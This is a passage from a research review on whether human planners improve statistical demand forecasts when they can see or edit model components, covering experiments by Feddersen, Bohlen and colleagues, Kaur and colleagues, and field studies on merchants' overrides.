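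Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that a stored set of labels may not reflect the true effects, since several sets can lead to the same adjustment. A retailer with an additive forecaster faces the same ambiguity after one rainy promotion, when either the rain curve or the promotion effect could be wrong. But both also have to fit other days, so the retailer can check the errors on dry promotions and on rainy days without a promotion before deciding which to change.

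## Do people make better corrections when they can see the components?

In most tests of editing tools, the developers or a few invited experts made the edits, and hardly anyone scored those edits on later data. Ordinary planners may get different results. Suppose a shop usually sells 100 units a week, and the model expects next week's promotion to add 30%. A manager who knows about the promotion but sees only the forecast of 130 may add 30% again and order 169. Showing the promotion's +30 on a separate line would probably prevent this. But untrained people also have more to misread when they see the components, and if they can edit them, they have more ways to make a good forecast worse.

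### One forecast in three interfaces

*Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (Feddersen, 2024) reports the closest experiment to this situation. Feddersen aimed to recruit 240 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept 230 after removing duplicates and people who finished in under three minutes. The workers were in the US and either had management or sales roles or were students hoping for such a job. Each acted as a product manager who had to sign off 14-day forecasts for three food products sold by Walmart. Prophet made the forecasts, so each was a sum of a level, a yearly season, a weekday effect and the effects of special events.

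The workers used one of three interfaces:

1. The opaque interface showed past sales and the forecast, and users could drag the forecast for any day up or down.
2. The transparent interface also showed the components and their contributions on any chosen day, but users could still change only the daily totals.
3. The editable interface also let users redraw the level and the yearly curve, and drag the effect of each weekday.

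The Memorial Day 2016 forecast for one product started from a level of 72 units. The model subtracted 28.4 units for the time of year and 16.5 for Monday, then added 43.1 for the holiday, giving about 70. Someone who saw only the 70 might think the model had left out the holiday.

Workers earned a 20-cent bonus for each percentage point they cut from Prophet's error, up to one dollar per product. Feddersen measured the size of their changes by summing them over the 14 days and dividing by the sum of Prophet's errors.

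| | Opaque | Components shown | Components editable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 75 | 77 | 78 |
| Share of forecasts changed | 86% | 78% | 62% |
| Size of changes, all forecasts | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Size of changes, changed forecasts only | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Final error divided by Prophet's error | 1.07 | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| Standard deviation of that ratio | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Satisfaction score | 5.13 | 4.74 | 4.31 |

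(The fourth row follows from the two above it.)

People who could see the components changed the forecasts less. The reduction from 0.38 with the opaque interface to 0.25 with the transparent one was statistically significant, as was the smaller reduction with the editable one. On average, all three groups made Prophet's forecasts worse, by 5% to 8%. These averages include forecasts that people left unchanged. The forecasts they did change got worse by about 8% with the opaque interface, 6% with the transparent one and 13% with the editable one.

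Feddersen reports in the abstract that editing components led to the most detrimental changes overall. The averages point that way, but the differences in accuracy between the groups were not significant (p = 0.54). The gap between 1.05 and 1.08 is only about one standard error, even if every forecast is treated as independent. The difference in spread is more striking, since the ratio varied twice as much with editable components as with visible ones. Four of the five largest changes were made in the editable interface, by people who had edited only components. It is easy to make a large change by accident this way, because raising the level by 10 units adds 140 units to the fortnight's total, while dragging one day's forecast up by 10 adds only 10.

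The satisfaction score averages four ratings, for understanding the model, the tool's usefulness, room for intuition and satisfaction with the final forecasts. The score differed significantly only between the opaque and editable interfaces. People with editable components rated their understanding at 3.70, against 4.57 for those who saw the same components without the editing tools. Both groups had received the same explanation of the model, so trying to edit the components may have made people realise how little they understood. The editable group also felt less able to use their intuition than the opaque group (4.23 against 5.21), although they had more ways to do so. In many comments, people from both groups with visible components said the tool was valuable but that they needed more time, experience or explanation.

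### The case that the experiment left out

Participants had no information about the products beyond what Prophet had. Most changes to a reasonable forecast can then only add noise, and one participant remarked that in practice she would have signed off the forecasts as they were. The bonus also encouraged changes, because it rewarded improvements and did not penalise mistakes. A change equally likely to cut or raise the error by 10% would not improve accuracy on average, but it would earn a dollar half the time, while leaving the forecast alone would earn nothing.

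The groups may also have differed from the start. Feddersen posted the three versions as separate tasks at the same time. The opaque version needed less explanation, so it paid the most per hour and filled fastest. He suspects that experienced workers chose it, which would also explain why that group said the bonus motivated them more (4.81 against 3.81 with editable components). Some of the extra changes in the opaque group may therefore be due to the workers rather than the interface.

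The final experiment's most important omission was the situation for which component editing exists, in which a known change affects one component. Feddersen had originally altered some series so that, in the last 16 weeks, sales were 30% higher on Mondays and 20% lower on Tuesdays. He did not refit Prophet, so its weekday component was wrong, and he told participants about recent changes on those two days. A user who could edit components could have fixed this by dragging two points, while one who could change only daily totals would have had to drag eight over the 28-day forecast then planned. In a pre-test with ten workers, about half found some crucial part of the task confusing, so Feddersen removed the altered series and shortened the forecast to 14 days.

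On average, people's changes improved forecasts only for products where Prophet was less accurate than simple exponential smoothing. In the clearest case, the forecast was visibly too low and people raised it. People can spot an error like that from a graph of past sales, so the components add little.

The experiment gives a company good reason to keep editing tools away from untrained staff who have no special information, but it provides much less evidence about operators who do have such information, for example that two factories will close on Friday.

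### Showing the curves once

A larger experiment tested the effect of seeing a model's components separately from the effect of being able to change its forecasts. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to predict hourly bike rentals in 20 situations, for a bonus that depended on their accuracy. Participants could use a GAM with six inputs, such as temperature and time of day. The team told everyone that the model's average error was 80 bikes and that average demand was 190. Only half of the participants saw the model's component curves.

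Each half also split into three groups. One group had to either accept the model's predictions for all 20 situations or work without them. The second had the same choice, but those who accepted could change each prediction by up to 50 bikes. The third saw every prediction and could change it freely. The average errors, in bikes, were:

| | Curves shown | Curves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| No changes allowed | 121.6 | 137.0 |
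| Changes of up to 50 | 105.8 | 113.4 |
| Free changes | 96.6 | 102.7 |

Letting people make small changes raised the share who chose the model from 51% to 74%. Seeing the curves hardly affected the choice (64% against 60%). Errors were lower with the curves in every row, but the overall difference of 7 bikes was not significant. The data are consistent with anything from a harm of about 4 bikes to a benefit of about 19. Bohlen and colleagues calculated that a study would need 1,289 people to detect an effect this small reliably.

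Letting people change the model's predictions improved accuracy mainly because it persuaded them to use the model. If the model's error of 80 bikes also held for these 20 situations, people in the strictest group who rejected the model missed by nearly 180 bikes on average, almost as much as the average demand. On the same assumption, people who could change the predictions freely were about 25% less accurate than the unchanged model. Only 68 of the 280 participants beat the model, and 67 of those 68 had access to its predictions.

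The display was also limited, because participants saw the curves before starting but had no table of contributions for each prediction. Bohlen and colleagues did not check whether anyone studied the curves. A planner who wants to know whether a forecast of 400 bikes already allows for rain needs the rain contribution for that hour. Feddersen's interface showed the contributions to each prediction, which may be why seeing components had a clearer effect on behaviour there.

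### Asking people whether a pattern exists

People may be better at deciding whether a series has a trend or a season than at drawing one. Petropoulos, Kourentzes and colleagues (2018), in *Judgmental selection of forecasting models*, tested this with 693 people, 90 of them forecasting practitioners and most of the rest students. Each person worked through 32 monthly series with five years of history. The software could forecast the next year with any of four exponential smoothing models, which differed in whether they included a trend and whether they included a season.

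One group (341 people) looked at the four forecasts and picked one. The other group (352 people) chose between the same four forecasts one component at a time. They ticked one box if they saw a trend and another if they saw a seasonal pattern, and the software then used the matching model.

The average person who ticked boxes scored as well as someone at the 75th percentile of the group that picked a forecast. Ticking boxes lowered the mean absolute scaled error by 0.05, or about 5%. On that measure, people who ticked boxes were as accurate as the standard automatic rule, the Akaike information criterion, and they were more accurate on mean absolute percentage error. They also chose the worst of the four models less often than the rule did. The rule chose a model with a trend for 22% of the series, although such a model was best for 44%. People who ticked boxes chose one 54% of the time,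 so they saw too many trends but missed fewer than the rule did.

Some of the gain may come from the extra graphs. The group that ticked boxes also received plots designed to reveal trends and seasons, with instructions for reading them, and the experiment did not test the plots separately. Still, ticking boxes limits the damage a person can do, because the software estimates the size of every effect. A wrong tick gives a poorer but still sensible forecast, while a careless stroke in Feddersen's editable interface could change the forecast by any amount. Individual skill accounted for little of the variation in accuracy, as one would expect when the software does the estimating.

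Averaging the forecasts from the person's model and the software's choice gave a lower scaled error than the software's choice alone in 90% of cases. It also cut the gap between the best and worst participants by more than half. So a planner's reading of the components can be useful even when nobody trusts it enough to replace the software's choice.

### Drawing the components in stages

An older tool let people draw the components themselves, without a model's forecast to start from. Edmundson (1990), in *Decomposition; a strategy for judgemental forecasting*, divided the work into three steps:

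1. Draw the trend and extend it into the future. The program then removes it from the graph.
2. Draw the seasonal pattern in what remains. The program removes that too.
3. Look for anything left in the residuals and extend it.

The program, called GRAFFECT, then added the parts together. Feddersen and Cleophas recount that Edmundson tested it with students on 68 monthly series from an early forecasting competition. The forecasts were significantly more accurate than unaided judgement. They were also more accurate than any statistical method in the competition, but not significantly so.

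Each step in GRAFFECT hides the patterns that the user has already dealt with, so a large December peak cannot distract them from a weak trend. But additive forecasters such as Prophet separate these patterns automatically, so GRAFFECT's gain over unaided judgement does not show how much people would gain by redrawing components that software has already fitted well. The tool's success does make it less likely that people in Feddersen's experiment did badly because they cannot handle components at all. Those people were changing a forecast that was already good, whereas GRAFFECT's users started without one.

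Splitting a problem into parts does not always improve an estimate. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, studied estimates that people build by multiplication. Evening demand from electric cars in ten years' time, for example, could be estimated as the number of cars times the energy each one draws. They reanalysed two earlier studies and found that splitting improved accuracy on nine problems with extreme and uncertain values, but not on six others. Tomorrow's national demand is neither extreme nor very uncertain, since forecasters know it to within a few per cent. Splitting is more likely to help with a new kind of load that has no history.

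### Breaking up what planners have heard

Planners also receive information that is not in the sales history, such as promotion plans, market research and enthusiastic remarks from the sales team. Sroginis (2021) simulated this in the laboratory for her thesis, *The use of contextual information in demand forecasting*. People mostly stayed close to the model's forecast, but they reacted to overoptimistic statements. In a second experiment, the software helped them deal with the information in separate parts. Their forecasts became more accurate, and they made fewer and smaller changes under every condition she tested.

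The same thesis examines a UK retailer whose planners could either change the final forecast or "tune" the model, for example by adding an input for a special event. Tuning resembles adding a holiday term to an additive forecaster, and one change can apply to many products at once. The planners could find events that mattered, but they added them inconsistently and too often, so tuning worked less well than Sroginis had expected. In a model with many event terms, each estimated from a few days, unnecessary terms fit noise and repeat it in the forecast the next time the event occurs.

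Splitting a forecast can also make exaggeration harder. The American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper* on *The Folly of Forecasting* describes a manufacturer that asked its forecasters to break demand down by source. Forecasts became more accurate and less optimistic, especially for products that were hard to predict, and the company managed its stock better. There was no improvement for products that depended on scarce resources, where staff had the strongest motive to exaggerate. A salesperson who wants a larger share of limited output can inflate the parts as easily as the total.

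### Reading a curve and acting on it

Doctors can learn to read component curves quickly. In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) trained a GA2M to predict deaths in intensive care and showed eight of its graphs to 12 doctors. After a ten-minute video, each doctor judged 30 yes-or-no statements, such as whether a breathing rate of 35 carried a lower risk than one of 30. They got 83% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

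The doctors typically rated their own understanding as "certain", but they disagreed about which graphs to remove from the model. The team had deliberately included four graphs that contradicted medical knowledge. Someone can therefore read a curve correctly and still not know whether to change it, as happened with the loan model in GAM Changer. Complicated shapes, weak effects, outliers and bins of uneven width all made the graphs harder to interpret.

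A more mixed group, the 25 people in the study of conditional curves in *Interpretability-by-Design*, scored about the same on five warm-up questions about an artificial model. They ranged from novices to experts in machine learning, and 83% of their answers were correct.

Technical training does not guarantee that people notice faults. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 in US census data. Six of them had an EBM with its component curves, and five had a boosted-tree model with SHAP explanations. The team had planted faults in the data and asked questions about each affected input:

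| Planted fault | Data scientists who noticed |
|---|---|
| Age replaced by the average, 38, for a tenth of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education included twice under different names | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours cut into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |

The false ages made the predictions spike at 38, much like the dip at 332 in the lung-function curve. Seven of the 11 participants missed the spike even when the question was about age, so Rudin's argument that readable models make mistakes easier to find holds only if the reader knows what to look for. The duplicated education input is a case of concurvity, and it makes education look less important than it is.

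Kaur and colleagues also surveyed 197 data scientists. Participants tended to trust the tools too much, partly because the tools were publicly available, and few could accurately describe what the graphs showed. They leaned towards putting the model into use even when they had seen something suspicious. They still did so when shown nonsensical explanations, though this was less common among the more experienced.

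Seeing how a model works can even make people worse at catching its errors. As Kaur and colleagues summarise it, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) varied the number of inputs in a model and whether people could see how it worked. People found it easier to predict what a model with few inputs would do. But neither feature made them more willing to follow its predictions, and people who saw too much detail were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. A control room that displays a table of 20 contributions has this problem, and listing the four largest and grouping the rest would probably reduce it.

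### Which corrections help in companies

Company planners often know things that aren't in the data, which laboratory participants usually don't. Planners also have motives besides accuracy for changing forecasts, such as looking busy or pleasing a colleague. Later literature cites a study of four companies by Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) as evidence that planners' changes are biased and inefficient.

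Fildes and Goodwin (2021) followed the forecasting process at a UK pharmaceutical company. As Feddersen recounts, large downward changes made the forecasts more accurate, while upward changes, especially small ones, made them less accurate on average. A planner who cuts a forecast sharply probably has a definite reason, such as a lost customer, while a small increase may reflect little more than hope. Studies of a UK healthcare company by Mathews and Diamantopoulos in the 1980s and 1990s also found that large changes helped more often than small ones. The managers there were good at identifying which forecasts needed changing, but their changes were too optimistic.

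Planners can have useful information even when their forecasts are no better than the model's. Blattberg and Hoch (1990) compared managers' forecasts with those of models in five companies and found them about equally accurate, but the managers' forecasts explained about a quarter of the variation that the models had missed. Combining the two improved accuracy.

Planners' corrections also add more when they draw on information the model lacks. In an experiment by Lim and O'Connor (1996), people forecast soft-drink sales at Bondi Beach and could use the temperature. They noticed whether temperature was a good predictor but gave it the wrong weight, and they did not improve with practice. An additive forecaster with a temperature curve would weight temperature better. Trapero and colleagues (2013) found that adjusting forecasts for promotions could improve them, particularly when the statistical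 model did not include promotions.

A planner therefore needs to know what the model already includes. In a case study by Vössing and colleagues (2022), an interface that listed the inputs behind a forecast led managers to make better changes to it. According to Feddersen and Cleophas, the managers got better at recognising when they had information the model lacked. A list of inputs shows less than a full set of component curves, but it may be enough to stop someone counting a promotion twice.

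### Feedback and written reasons

*Judgmental Adjustments of Previously Adjusted Forecasts* (Önkal, Gönül and Lawrence, 2008) describes an experiment by Lim and O'Connor (1995) in which people kept making harmful changes to forecasts even when they could see the cost. Students played a marketing manager with a good statistical forecast, and their pay depended on accuracy. The screen showed both what they had earned and what they would have earned by accepting every forecast, but they kept changing the forecasts and losing money. In a second version, the researchers secretly improved the forecast by averaging it with the actual outcome, and the students still made it worse.

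A running total of lost earnings shows that the changes do harm overall, but not which ones to stop making. Components allow more specific feedback. Suppose the forecast is 100 units, and a planner adds 20 to the promotion effect and takes 10 off the weather effect. The final forecast is 110 and sales turn out to be 125, so the error is 15. Without the promotion change it would have been 35, and without the weather change it would have been 5. The promotion change therefore reduced the error by 20 units, and the weather change increased it by 10. If this pattern held over a few dozen forecasts, the planner could see that the promotion changes help and the weather changes do not. None of these experiments gave people feedback of this kind, so it is not known whether it would work better than a running total.

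Involving people earlier can also reduce needless changes. Önkal and colleagues report that in a 2002 experiment by Lawrence, Goodwin and Fildes, people who had chosen the forecasting method and its settings changed 16% of the forecasts, compared with 37% for people who had not. In Feddersen's experiment, people also intervened less often when they had the editable interface, but their changes were not smaller.

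One simple way to reduce harmful changes is to make forecasts slightly harder to change. Goodwin (2000) found that when people had to request a change explicitly or give a reason for it, they made fewer harmful changes and just as many useful ones. But in a 2011 experiment by Goodwin and others, people whose options were too limited made larger and more harmful changes. *Against Your Better Judgment?* (2007), which draws on a survey of 149 forecasters and four case studies, concludes that many organisations would forecast better if they limited their changes to statistical forecasts. Written reasons also help the next person who reviews the forecast. Önkal and colleagues told one group of students that an expert had already adjusted a set of forecasts and told another group that the same forecasts had not been adjusted. The first group changed the forecast ranges less, so one department's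 unexplained change may go unchallenged by the next.

### Changing a forecast or overruling a decision

The strongest field evidence comes from two experiments that measured profit. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) describes a large experiment at a chain of spare-parts shops, where an algorithm uses a demand forecast to decide how much stock to hold. Profits were 4.92% higher on average when merchants could change the forecast than under full automation. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020) describes an earlier experiment at a car-parts retailer, where merchants could override a data-driven tool's decisions. Their overrides reduced profit by 5.77%.

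Neither experiment compared the two kinds of override directly, so other differences between the tools or the merchants could explain the opposite results. The experiments therefore don't establish that people should correct the inputs to a calculation and leave the rest to software, though correcting an input does leave less to work out. A merchant who knows that a new garage has opened nearby can raise the demand forecast and let the algorithm work out the extra stock, whereas one who overrides the order has to estimate the demand and work out the stock as well. Merchants in the 2025 experiment also changed the demand forecast itself, not its components, so the result supports component editing only by analogy.

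In both experiments, the benefit depended on the product. In the earlier one, overrides raised profit on products whose sales were still growing and lowered it on mature and declining ones. A new product has little history, so a merchant is more likely to know something that the data do not show. Kesavan and colleagues found that a product's profit margin, stage of life and supplier size helped to explain when changes were beneficial, because these factors affect merchants' motivation, opportunity and ability to make good changes.

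They also found that more accurate forecasts did not necessarily mean higher profits. Suppose a missed sale loses £20 and an unsold part costs £2 to keep. Demand is 10, the software forecasts 7 and the merchant forecasts 15, and the shop stocks exactly the forecast amount. The merchant's error is larger (5 against 3) but costs £10, while the software's costs £60. Grid operators also face unequal costs, so an experiment that scores their corrections only by average error, as Feddersen's and Bohlen's did with their participants, could rank the interfaces in the wrong order for a control room.
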